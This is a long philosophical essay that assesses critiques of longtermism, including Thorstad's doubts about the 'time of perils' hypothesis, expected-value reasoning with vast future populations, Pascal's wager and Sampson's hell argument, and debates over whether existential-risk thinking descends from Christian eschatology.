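Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle space to stay alive, and Musk gives this as a reason for going to Mars. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but natural disasters make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six risk estimate. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would defeat a machine able to take over the Earth, and he thinks terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth with a virus could probably get it to Mars. Colonies around other stars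 might have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but people won't build those for many millennia.

Others hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow up to be patient, prudent and united. Thorstad complains that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk so much. He tries to estimate how much unity would help. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the people extinction would kill. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so uniting the world would give their rulers less than seven times as many people to protect. For the United States, with about 4%, it would be about twenty-five times as many. Both increases are far smaller than the reduction in risk to be explained, from one in six to one in 10,000, which is a factor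 of nearly 1,700.

This seems slightly unfair to Ord. Unity would make governments care about more people, but it would also remove some of the reasons for building dangerous weapons. Two countries in an arms race may both know that the race is dangerous and still be afraid to stop. A world without such rivalries might be safer by much more than a factor of twenty-five. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown how we would reach such a world. He makes a similar point about patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

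In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner published an economic argument based on a model of growth and existential risk. In his model, some people produce goods, whose consumption raises the risk, and others produce safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their happiness and they have more to lose by dying, so they move workers into producing safety. Under certain conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve.

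Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several doubts. Most of the risk that worries longtermists comes from new technology, not from consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that people spend the right amount on safety, but every country would prefer to let the others pay. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also find the argument inconclusive. They suggest that faster growth could even raise the risk, for instance by making advanced AI arrive before the governments and companies in charge of it have better values.

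Thorstad leaves out the argument from superintelligence, which he says is too complicated for a single paper. This is a large omission because many longtermists expect AI to end the danger, as Torres's quotations from Bostrom and Tallinn show. If humanity survived the one in ten risk that Ord assigned to AI, his other risks would still come to about 7% a century, and at that rate the future would be worth only twelve or thirteen more centuries. The AI would also have to prevent nearly all the other disasters for the future to be worth much more than that.

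A machine with that much control could also make a bad government permanent. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* describes a dictator who uses an AI police force to prevent rebellion and an AI army to prevent a coup, and who then hands power to an AI with the dictator's goals. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi think it highly likely that AI-enforced institutions will lock in values and distributions of power this century. Humanity might be extremely safe from extinction under such a dictatorship, but it wouldn't have existential security, because permanently losing every better future is itself an existential catastrophe.

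### Forecast or article of faith

Nobody can wait a million years to check that the risk stays low, but people can test many of the steps that are supposed to lead to lasting safety. They can find out whether richer countries spend a larger share of their income on safety, whether treaties on biological weapons hold, and whether engineers can build powerful AI systems that reliably do what people intend. If most of the answers were no, a reasonable longtermist would become less confident.

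Under the hypothesis, the value of acting now also depends on how soon the danger ends. If it ends in ten centuries rather than one, the value falls from 833v to 162v, and if it ends in fifty, almost none of the value remains. By contrast, someone who believed in eventual safety purely on faith could keep postponing it without weakening their argument.

Longtermists don't have to be sure of the time of perils hypothesis, either. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger will end after this century and a 90% chance that it never will, halving the present risk is worth about 84v (0.1 × 833v + 0.9 × 0.5v). Even at 1% it is worth nearly 9v. Thorstad shows that the arguments for the hypothesis are weak, but a longtermist can accept this and still give it a 1% chance. Giving it even a 10% chance hardly requires faith. However, the smaller the chance, the more the case depends on multiplying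 a small probability by an enormous value.

A longtermist does deserve the criticism if they use Ord's one in six estimate to persuade people that the danger is urgent but merely assume that safety will follow. That is closer to preaching than to forecasting, because they haven't defended the claim about safety.

### Multiplying by very large numbers

The largest sums come from Bostrom. In his 2013 paper he estimated that a civilisation of computer-simulated minds could produce at least 10⁵⁴ years of conscious experience. Torres's essay in Current Affairs turns this into 10⁵⁴ "conscious beings", but Bostrom was counting life-years, which he said amounted to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then supposed that the estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, and asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. That reduction is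 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰, so the sum is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom's own answer was a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which understates his result by a factor of ten billion. Even an error that large makes no difference to his conclusion. That should worry anyone who relies on the method, because it means the precise numbers matter little and almost any guess would have led to the same advice.

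Greaves and MacAskill claim that a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is worth a million lives. They base this on their most cautious estimate of the number of people still to come, 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity lasts a million years with ten billion lives in each century. The Global Priorities Institute's summary gets the same total from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years.

Thorstad's model shows that even this cautious estimate depends heavily on the level of future risk. With ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of one in six, the expected future contains 50 billion lives rather than a hundred trillion. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves about 600 lives (10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10¹⁰). For the same cut to save a million lives, the risk in later centuries has to fall to about one in 10,000 per century. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate therefore requires humanity to become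 much safer than Ord thinks it is now.

They also compare what $100 could achieve in different areas. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives in the near future. The other figures depend on how many people will live in the future.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10¹⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ are to come | If 10²⁴ are to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
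| Detecting large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the cautious estimate, mosquito nets do better than asteroid detection and slightly better than preparing for pandemics. Only work on AI does better than nets. The figure for AI is based on the assumptions that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century and that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence for this, but they regard both assumptions as very conservative. Many people would agree about the first. The second is harder to judge, since nobody knows what a billion dollars of research would prevent.

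They prefer 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which makes even asteroid detection millions of times better than bed nets. The estimate is so high because the largest imaginable future dominates the average. A 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, however likely it is that they never leave the solar system. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ simulated people is larger still. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* gives Bostrom's estimate without digital people as 10³⁵ lives.

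### Pascal's wager and the possibility of hell

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a sensible gambler would believe in God. A believer gives up little and gains infinite happiness if God exists, so believing is a good bet even if the chance that God exists is small. Critics see the same reasoning in longtermism, with a vast future in place of heaven.

The comparison is partly fair. Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe choice, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Most of us would save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always ranks the gamble above the safe choice when the prize is large enough. Greaves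 and MacAskill regard this as one of the most likely ways their argument could fail.

They offer two defences. The first is that refusing such gambles also has strange consequences. Imagine a long series of bets, each with a slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before and a far larger prize. Anyone who prefers the safe first bet to the very unlikely last one must at some point turn down a far larger prize because of a tiny drop in the odds. The second defence is that the chances in question aren't very small. They estimate that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, and cyclists wear helmets to reduce a risk of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride.

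That is a good answer for a government but a weaker one for individuals. At the same rate, someone who gives $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that we are unlikely to find everyday decisions that depend on such odds. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) tries to allow for how hard it is to make a predictable difference to the far future. He concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong if we are happy to act on minuscule chances of enormous benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those chances.

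In *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, Eric Sampson, a philosopher at Purdue University, makes an argument in which salvation in the religious sense competes with longtermism for the same money. He asks longtermists to consider "religious catastrophe", in which trillions of people go to hell for ever because they rejected the true God or religion. He thinks this would be worse than extinction, because it never ends, and at least as likely as many of the disasters that longtermists worry about. Some 57% of people are Christians or Muslims. In a 2020 survey, nearly 19% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards belief in God. If a third of those believe in hell, about 6% of a very sceptical profession does.

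Sampson then argues that longtermists should either fund efforts to prevent religious catastrophe, perhaps by paying missionaries, or stop working on any other risk whose reduction has a similar or lower expected value, which he thinks would rule out most or all of their causes. He doesn't ask anyone to believe in God for the sake of a reward, so he avoids the usual objection that people can't choose what they believe. To the objection that there are many religions, he replies that donors should back the likelier ones, because a ticket with a one in three chance of infinite bliss is better than one with a one in 10,000 chance.

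On the Effective Altruism Forum, Cody Fenwick noticed a mistake in the argument from philosophers. A profession can be very sceptical on average even if the 6% who believe in hell are no more sceptical than anyone else. Another commenter thought hell deserved an extremely small probability, because the number of people who believe in it isn't evidence that it exists. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that anyone can invent a religion with higher stakes, in which an infinite number of people go to hell whenever one person sins. If the size of the stakes decides which religion to choose, people should choose the invented one over Christianity and Islam.

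Fenwick's best objection is that missionaries might do harm. Some religions teach that people go to hell for believing in another religion, so a donor who backs the wrong one could make things infinitely worse. Sampson's comparison to lottery tickets misses this, because holding the wrong ticket brings no punishment. People working to prevent nuclear war are in a better position. They may not know how much a treaty helps, but they can count warheads, and they have good reason to think that fewer are better.

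Sampson could still insist that one religion is slightly more likely than the others, and that with infinite stakes a slight difference is enough. Someone who always maximises expected value, however small the probabilities, has no easy answer to that. Longtermists who don't want to fund missionaries therefore need to set some lower limit on the probabilities they consider, and they have to apply it to non-religious conclusions too. Their indifference to hell suggests that most of them already have a limit. They use a scientific view of the world to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and then calculate expected values.

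### Whether large stakes excuse harm

Torres thinks that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". The argument relies partly on an example from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who himself takes existential risk seriously. The head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth. Nobody knows who he is or exactly where. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, removing that risk is worth 100 million lives. That is more than Germany's population of about 84 million, so a president who trusted the calculation might decide to destroy the country.

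The temptation depends on assuming a time of perils. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, with ten billion lives in each century, removing a one-in-a-million risk this century would be worth about 60,000 lives, and bombing Germany would be monstrous even by the president's own arithmetic. Torres's objection therefore applies most strongly to people who expect lasting safety soon.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the worry about atrocities in a footnote. They say longtermism wouldn't justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution had led to a freer world, because moral rules against killing innocent people are absolute or nearly so, and good results alone don't justify breaking them. They add that people can almost always do about as much good for the long term without breaking such rules, as the French could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. The president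 could likewise ask the German police for help.

But if a "nearly" absolute rule gives way once enough lives are at stake, 10²⁴ future lives may well be enough. Greaves and MacAskill do say that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes. A longtermist who thinks the same of mass killing has a complete answer to Häggström's example, but only by adding a moral rule to the theory. People who trust only the multiplication would still favor using the bomb, so they are as dangerous as Torres fears.

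Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Someone who thinks that longtermism is probably true, but that a theory of individual rights might be true instead, has reason to avoid acts that would be terrible if the rival theory were right. This reasoning works only if the longtermist doesn't weigh the theories by how much would be at stake if each were true. Otherwise the theory with the largest stakes will again determine what to do, even if it is unlikely to be true.

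The value of keeping options open is also on the side of restraint, because dead people can't be brought back if the prediction that justified killing them proves wrong. Such predictions are very unreliable. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we can't be justified in believing that anything we do now will have more than a negligible good effect on the world more than a billion years from now. If he is right, nobody can appeal to that future to excuse a certain harm today. (Nobody can appeal to it to justify anything else either, so longtermists can't use the argument for this purpose alone.)

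Much of what longtermists defend requires far less than Torres's examples suggest. Greaves and Tarsney say that the standard argument is about which actions have the most value and doesn't establish which are permissible. It supports only what they call "minimal longtermism", which might mean spending less than 2% of the world's income on the risks from dangerous technology. Beyond that point, the best remaining projects might do no more good than helping people alive today. An "expansive" longtermism, which might direct more than half of the world's income towards the far future, needs arguments that are much more speculative. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad suspects that the view applies to fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

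### Crary on existing institutions

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) argues that longtermism protects the economic and political institutions that cause much of the suffering in the world. This concerns her more than what longtermists might do in an emergency. She thinks theiss problem follows from their method, which tries to add up wellbeing from no particular point of view. But to recognise an injustice, such as the violence suffered by an Indigenous people, we have to understand its history and the institutions that keep it going. If we leave out those details, we can't recognise the injustice, and so can't see why a movement against it matters.

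Climate change is her main example. She says that Ord and MacAskill consider only remedies, such as clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, that fit existing economic arrangements. They rank climate change below AI and engineered viruses because it is less likely to kill everyone, although it is already killing and displacing large numbers of people. She thinks this helps explain why the movement attracts rich donors. It lets them think of themselves as saviours of the world without asking whether the system that made them rich is part of the problem.

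Crary's complaint is a lot like Karl Marx's complaint about religion, though she doesn't rest it on a comparison with religion. Marx thought the hope of heaven consoled people for their misery and so helped to keep them from changing the conditions that caused it. In Crary's account, the consolation mainly benefits the rich.

Crary is right that it is easier to estimate the effect of a mosquito net than that of a political movement, and that people who rely on estimates may neglect what they can't measure. But that doesn't mean they can't see injustice at all. Historians and activists can explain why an institution is unjust, and someone with a limited budget still has to decide which injustice to work on. Numbers can help with that decision even if they can't replace the explanation. Crary goes further and says that there is no coherent abstract question about whether creating more happy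 people makes the world better. She seems to dismiss the question too quickly, because people argue intelligibly about whether it would be bad for humanity to die out peacefully.

Longtermists also sometimes challenge the powerful. Greaves and Tarsney's minimal version includes legal regulation of dangerous technologies, which could cost technology companies a great deal of money. Crary mentions MacAskill's statement that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but she dismisses it as "empty rhetoric" because he then recommends donating to effective charities. Donations are arguably a much weaker remedy than his diagnosis calls for. But if Crary treats friendly remarks about business as evidence for her theory and hostile ones as rhetoric, it is hard to see what MacAskill could write that would count against it.

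Her point about democracy doesn't depend on any of this. A few donors decide how large sums of money affect everyone's future, and the public has little say. She acknowledges that large charitable foundations in general have this problem. It may be worse in longtermism's case because future people can't object to what is done in their name, though they can't object to what any government does either.

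### Evidence about conduct

Neither Torres nor Crary reports a longtermist who has killed or injured anyone for the sake of the far future. Torres's evidence about violence is mostly written statements, especially Bostrom's suggestions that preemptive violence and a global surveillance system should remain options for preventing catastrophe. Governments already keep both options open against much smaller threats, which may be alarming but doesn't make Bostrom unusual.

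Torres also criticizes Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, were "mere ripples" in the great sea of life. The remark is callous, and a person who always thought that way might well become indifferent to suffering. But Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, is less dismissive than the phrase suggests. It calls a genocide that wipes out a people a "terminal" disaster for them, the same word it uses for human extinction.

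The evidence about intolerance is more direct. Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, says he criticised one of the movement's ideas in its Facebook group, and that within an hour someone had deleted his post and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had phoned to tell him not to question the movement. The philosopher Simon Knutsson wrote that he feared for his safety after publishing a critique. If Jenkins's account is accurate, he was treated badly. But he was criticising something connected with Giving What We Can, which was set up to fight poverty, so the incident is better evidence of a young organisation protecting its reputation than of the effect of believing that 10⁵⁴ life-years are at stake.

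Beckstead's claim that saving lives in rich countries might matter more is a better test because its reasoning about the far future pointed towards neglecting the poor. He later added a note to his thesis saying that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally give priority to worse-off countries. Crary replies that Beckstead hasn't withdrawn the reasoning. That is a fair criticism of his philosophy, but his practical advice now agrees with hers.

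Ordinary people who care about extinction don't seem to become fanatical about it. *How important is the end of humanity?*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. The participants thought preventing extinction was a global priority and deserved far more resources, but didn't put it above every other problem. Probably few of them were longtermists, so the studies are evidence about concern for extinction rather than about longtermism.

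The most damaging case is Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By Crary's account, MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then a student, in 2012 to earn a lot of money and give it away. FTX's charitable fund later promised $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, both of which had ties to MacAskill. The company went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Some effective altruists had raised concerns about him as early as 2018. Perhaps others ignored these concerns because they thought his money would do so much good for the future, which is what we would expect if Torres is right. But universities and museums, which don't believe that trillions of lives depend on their funding, have also taken money from donors they had reason to distrust.

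## Whether religious ancestry discredits an idea

Some critics object to where longtermist ideas came from, whatever longtermists do with them. If the hope of a long and glorious future is really Christian hope with God taken out, they say, people who no longer believe in God should be wary of it. The argument has four steps:

1. The idea came from theology.
2. It still appeals to people mainly because theology left them expecting something of the kind.
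3. They would have those expectations whether or not the idea was true.
4. So the idea's appeal is weaker evidence for it than people suppose.

Historians can check step 1 by finding out who read whom. Step 2 is much harder to establish, because people often keep an old idea for new and better reasons. Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only that we should trust the idea less. Anyone who concludes that the idea must be false commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it.

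### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

The best-known argument of this kind is about progress. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Löwith wrote that many ancient Greeks thought events repeat in endless cycles, whereas Jews and Christians believed in a single history that leads to the kingdom of God. He argued that modern people who believe in progress are "still Jews and Christians" without realising it, because they still think of history as a line that leads somewhere better, even though they no longer expect the kingdom.

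Löwith's argument concerns justification as well as ancestry. Medieval Christians had a reason to think history had a goal, because they believed God had set one and revealed it. Löwith thought the goal was an illusion, and that modern believers in progress have kept the conclusion after giving up the premise that supported it. Midgley made much the same complaint about scientists who promise salvation without God.

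Blumenberg replied in the 1960s, most fully in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). Jones summarises his objections in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter on how scholars should study such borrowings. Christian eschatology is about an event that breaks into history from outside, when God brings the present world to an end. People who believe in progress expect more of what is already going on, such as better medicine and better machines. So the two ideas differ in structure, and one can't simply be the other in disguise. (Some historians think this contrast is too sharp. Many nineteenth-century Protestants, for instance, expected the world to improve gradually before Christ returned.)

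Blumenberg also thought that critics used the word "secularisation" to attack modern beliefs. It implies that these beliefs are property stolen from the church, which makes them look illegitimate before anyone has examined them.

Blumenberg still had to explain why some theories of progress look so religious. Marx, for example, thought that history was heading for a classless society. Blumenberg's explanation, which he called reoccupation, is that Christianity offered an answer to what all of history means, from creation to the end, and so taught people to expect one. They gradually lost confidence in the Christian answer, partly because the expected end of the world never came, but they kept asking the question. Meanwhile, a more modest idea of progress had developed independently. Astronomers, for instance, could see that they knew more than their predecessors because they had inherited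 centuries of observations. Later philosophers expanded this idea into a law of all history to replace the Christian answer.

On Blumenberg's account, the idea of progress is new, but philosophers used it to answer an old question. His argument suggests that we should limit our belief in progress to its original scope, rather than give it up as Löwith's argument suggests.

His theory is hard to test because nobody can directly observe that a question has persisted after people stopped believing its answer. But it implies that people never influenced by Christianity should feel less need for history to have a point. The Greeks, whom Löwith himself contrasts with Christians, are some evidence for this.

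### Reoccupation and existential risk

Moynihan suspects that something similar has happened with existential risk. Christianity taught people what would finally become of humanity and promised that good would triumph over evil. As people came to doubt this, scientists were finding out that species go extinct and that the sun will burn out, and physicists later built weapons that might kill everyone. These developments support the modest idea that human beings could die out, that this would be terrible, and that we can make it less likely. People go beyond that idea when they also use it to say what will finally become of humanity, for example that a friendly superintelligence will settle every disagreement and bring history to a happy end. Moynihan calls ideas like existential risk "treacherously well-shaped" for filling the gaps that religion left.

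If he is right, longtermists can keep the modest idea and drop the rest, but it isn't always easy to tell where the modest idea starts being stretched. Wanting to prevent extinction because eight billion people would die is clearly modest, while hoping that future art will make amends for every past death goes well beyond that. Regretting the loss of 10²⁴ possible lives is somewhere in between. On this view humanity has a huge importance in the universe, as it did in Christianity, but that importance rests on a calculation anyone can inspect and reject.

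Moynihan's example is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote mournfully that all human achievement would perish with the solar system. Moynihan thinks Russell could feel cheated of eternity only because part of him still believed he deserved it. This may be true of Russell, but it is risky to infer such a belief from sadness about a loss. Many people are sad that the dodo died out without believing they were owed its survival.

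### Moynihan's two positions

Moynihan used to deny that religious ideas of apocalypse had any connection to modern ideas about existential risk. When an interviewer asked him about the connection around the time he published *X-Risk*, he answered, "To be blunt, none." He called the two "false friends", like the English word "gift" and the German word *Gift*, which means poison.

His reason was that the two ideas have opposite implications for morality. In an apocalypse, the end of the world reveals the meaning of history, God judges everyone, and moral law prevails. In an extinction, the only beings we know of who care about right and wrong disappear, and the physical universe continues without them. He added that believers in an apocalypse can be nonchalant because good will win whatever they do, while people who understand extinction have a reason to try to prevent it. That is unfair to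 the many Christians who have feared the Last Judgement and tried to live better because of it, though their fear gave them a reason to look after their souls and no particular reason to protect the species.

A second chapter by Jones, *The Paradox of Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, supports the contrast. Jones finds four beliefs in the Book of Revelation: that society is thoroughly corrupt, that a crisis is coming, that God will direct the crisis, and that a perfect and lasting kingdom will follow. In the secular version, human or natural forces direct the crisis instead. People who hold either version welcome the crisis because they expect it to remove the corruption that prevents a perfect world. People who work to prevent pandemics want the crisis never to happen. Jones contrasts Christian hope with what the theologian Jürgen Moltmann calls "exterminism", the expectation that war or environmental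 collapse will destroy life on a vast scale and that nothing will redeem the loss. Moynihan's description of extinction is close to exterminism.

The contrast is less clear for people who think that superintelligence is both the greatest danger and the way to a nearly perfect world. But even they would presumably prefer to reach that world without the danger, whereas in Revelation the destruction of the wicked is one of the aims.

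In a February 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, Moynihan still distinguishes apocalypse from extinction, and still thinks that fear of extinction is modern and often reasonable. But he now says that a new idea can serve an old need, and that people who ask what will finally become of goodness in the universe are especially likely to stretch sensible ideas until they meet "essentially theological needs". He suspects he did this himself at the end of *X-Risk*.

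The two positions are more compatible than they look. The interview was about whether the idea of extinction is old, while the essay is mostly about what people want from that idea. Moynihan's unqualified "none" was too strong, but he can withdraw it without giving up the history in his book.

He probably overstated his case in the interview too. He said that we were "duty-bound to discover" our own possible extinction, that this discovery was part of humanity's coming of age, and that protecting ethical beings was "the imperative behind all imperatives". A story in which humanity grows up by learning its highest duty gives history a direction and a moral, much as the older stories did. A sympathetic reviewer of *X-Risk* asked how far this duty goes. If only rational beings have unconditional value, it might be acceptable to sacrifice every other animal and every forest to save them, which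 many people would find abhorrent.

### Torres's history of the idea

Torres has also written a history of how people came to think about extinction, and summarises it in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023). The history begins with the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who was born around 570 BC. He knew of fossils of sea creatures found on dry land in Malta and Paros, and concluded that the earth alternates between wet and dry periods. In his view, each wet period drowns the whole human race, which later reappears. Torres calls this temporary disappearance extinction in the "weak" sense, and permanent disappearance extinction in the "strong" sense.

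According to Torres, Christianity made even weak extinction nearly unthinkable. If every person has an immortal soul, humanity can't cease to exist. God's plan also requires human beings, because without them there would be nobody to reward or punish at the end. Torres (2017) makes the same point about Islam, and cites a 2009 survey by Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee as evidence that most Christians still reject the possibility of extinction.

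In the nineteenth century many educated Europeans lost their faith, and permanent extinction became conceivable. Physicists also gave them a reason to expect it. The second law of thermodynamics, worked out in the 1850s, implied that the sun would eventually burn out and the earth would freeze, though not for millions of years. Torres dates the fear of extinction in the near future to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected and scattered radioactive particles around the globe. People had already worried that a nuclear war would destroy civilisation, but after the test they began to worry that it would kill everyone.

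Moynihan puts the change earlier than Torres does. He says that by the 1770s people were calculating the odds of a comet hitting the earth, and that some were proposing ways to deflect one. He also gives more weight to the decline of a different belief, that the universe is full of inhabited worlds and that whatever nature loses in one place it will replace in another. As long as people believed this, even the destruction of the earth would have seemed no great loss. Torres replies, in effect, that early speculation about disasters had little evidence behind it and few people took it seriously.

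Both historians probably exaggerate a little. Torres says that asking a medieval Christian whether humanity could go extinct would have been like asking whether a circle can have corners. But late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished between what God had ordained and what he had the power to do. A God with unlimited power could presumably have wiped out the human race, souls included. Christians were confident that he wouldn't, but that doesn't mean they couldn't imagine it.

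Still, Torres's history makes it harder to dismiss existential risk as disguised Christianity. If people had to stop trusting in providence before they could take extinction seriously, the idea of extinction is hardly a secularized Christian doctrine. The first chapter of *Human Extinction* (Torres 2024) is even titled "An Apocalypse Without Kingdom". Torres can consistently answer that only the fear of extinction is modern, while the hope of a paradise in space is old. But then the argument from religious ancestry applies only to the hope, not to the estimates of danger.

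### Influence and likeness

A critic needs more than a likeness to show that the hope came from religion. Jones points out that rain will wet a neighbour's driveway, but a wet driveway doesn't prove that it has rained, because the neighbour may have a sprinkler. Likewise, a writer who has absorbed the Book of Revelation will probably write about catastrophe, but so will a writer who has only read about wars. Scholars who infer religious influence from catastrophic imagery commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

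One of Jones's cases is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote during the English Civil War that life without government would be "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". The political theorist Alison McQueen argues that Hobbes took this picture partly from the apocalyptic preaching of his day. Jones replies that Hobbes says where he got it. Hobbes mentions the peoples of America, the early Germans, and Cain's murder of Abel, and he had also translated Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War.

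A resemblance to religion can still be evidence of religious influence, but its strength depends on how common the shared feature is among writers without that influence. Suppose that 90% of religiously influenced writers on extinction describe catastrophes, and so do 80% of the others. If we start with even odds that a writer was influenced, finding a catastrophe in their book should raise our estimate only to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Now suppose that 30% of influenced writers say that the future must make amends to the dead, and only 1% of the others do. Finding that claim should raise our estimate from even odds to about 97% (0.30 ÷ 0.31). These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why critics should look for features that are rare among other writers, rather than for common ones such as predictions of catastrophe.

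Friedrich Engels passes Jones's own test of explicit reference because he praised Thomas Müntzer, an apocalyptic preacher of the Reformation. Jones admits the test will miss writers who borrowed without saying so, and thinks we should say we don't know in such cases.

Fyodorov, the Russian librarian who wanted to raise the dead, easily passes this test. Dumsday (2020) explains in *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection* that Fyodorov believed death was no part of nature as God intended it. Human beings were meant to control nature but lost that control in the Fall, and the proper aim of science was to win it back, starting with things like rainfall and ending with death. God would raise the dead through human technology rather than by a miracle. The resurrected would need somewhere to live, so people would settle other planets and alter their own bodies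 to suit them. Dumsday reports that Fyodorov's influence on present-day Russian transhumanists is explicit, so there is a real line of descent from theology to a movement that Torres and Gebru group with longtermism.

Cosmism's influence doesn't obviously extend to the philosophers at Oxford. In *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay in The Latecomer, Jonathan Ratcliffe finds that cosmists and longtermists both want people to live among the stars and both deny that disaster is inevitable. (Fyodorov thought that human effort could avert even Judgement Day.) But Fyodorov felt a duty to the dead, while longtermists are concerned with people who don't exist yet. He wanted all of humanity to commit itself to one task, whereas MacAskill fears "lock-in", in which a single set of values becomes permanent, and would like people to spend centuries reflecting before they settle other stars. Ratcliffe says that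 longtermism has utilitarian foundations, and that cosmism was practically unknown outside the Russian-speaking world for most of the Soviet period. The essay offers no evidence that any longtermist got the shared ideas from a cosmist.

Ratcliffe nevertheless concludes that we are all "still Christians, at least genealogically". This applies to the critics as much as to longtermists, as does Moynihan's remark about the traces of monotheism.

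Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit from whom Wright borrowed the noosphere, is another religious ancestor whose influence is easy to document. As a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, he watched the moon rise over the trenches one night and thought that the earth would one day be just as dead. Yet he was certain that intelligence would survive by leaving human flesh behind. He later wrote that this would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan points out that this closely resembles the views of people today who would let machines replace us. Teilhard's view is much less like longtermism, since he thought that nothing could stop the rise of intelligence and regarded even the war as a growing pain.

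Moynihan also notices a likeness between medieval theology and research on AI. Theologians such as Ockham worried about what an all-powerful God might do if nothing restrained him, and researchers now worry about what a superintelligent machine might do if it doesn't share human aims. But anyone who thinks seriously about a being with enormous power will soon ask what would stop it from doing harm, so the researchers could easily have reached the question independently.

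The impartial point of view is a harder case. Longtermists judge whole futures as better or worse without siding with anyone in them, and Moynihan thinks this standpoint resembles that of an all-knowing divine judge. There is some reason to suspect that it descends from religious belief. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who greatly influenced later utilitarians, wrote of "the point of view of the Universe". He had earlier resigned his Cambridge fellowship because he could no longer accept the doctrines of the Church of England. A man raised to believe that God watches over everyone equally might well want to keep that impartial view after he stopped believing in God.

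But people have other reasons to be impartial. Two brothers dividing an inheritance may ask a stranger to decide because neither trusts the other to be fair, and they don't need to think of the stranger as God. The first premise of longtermism requires only this ordinary fairness, applied to people born at different times. Ranking entire histories of the cosmos is more ambitious, since nobody can see them all, and the old picture of God may make this seem more natural than it is.

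Research on existential risk is also too varied to have a single ancestor. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, divides it into several "waves" with different definitions, methods and motivating values. We may learn very little about the other waves by tracing the origins of one.

### When an origin is a reason to look again

Once there is good independent evidence for an idea, it doesn't matter who thought of it or why. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, suspected that people liked such theories because they sounded like Genesis. He may have been right about some of them, but that stopped mattering in 1965, when two radio astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the early universe.

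Sometimes, however, finding out where a belief came from shows that there was never much evidence for it. In 1798 the English geographer James Rennell drew a long range of mountains, the Mountains of Kong, across a map of West Africa. Other mapmakers copied them for most of a century, until a French explorer went there and found that they didn't exist. A reader who saw the mountains in forty atlases would naturally have felt sure they were real. Learning that all forty went back to Rennell wouldn't have proved otherwise, but it would have given the reader a very good reason to have someone check.

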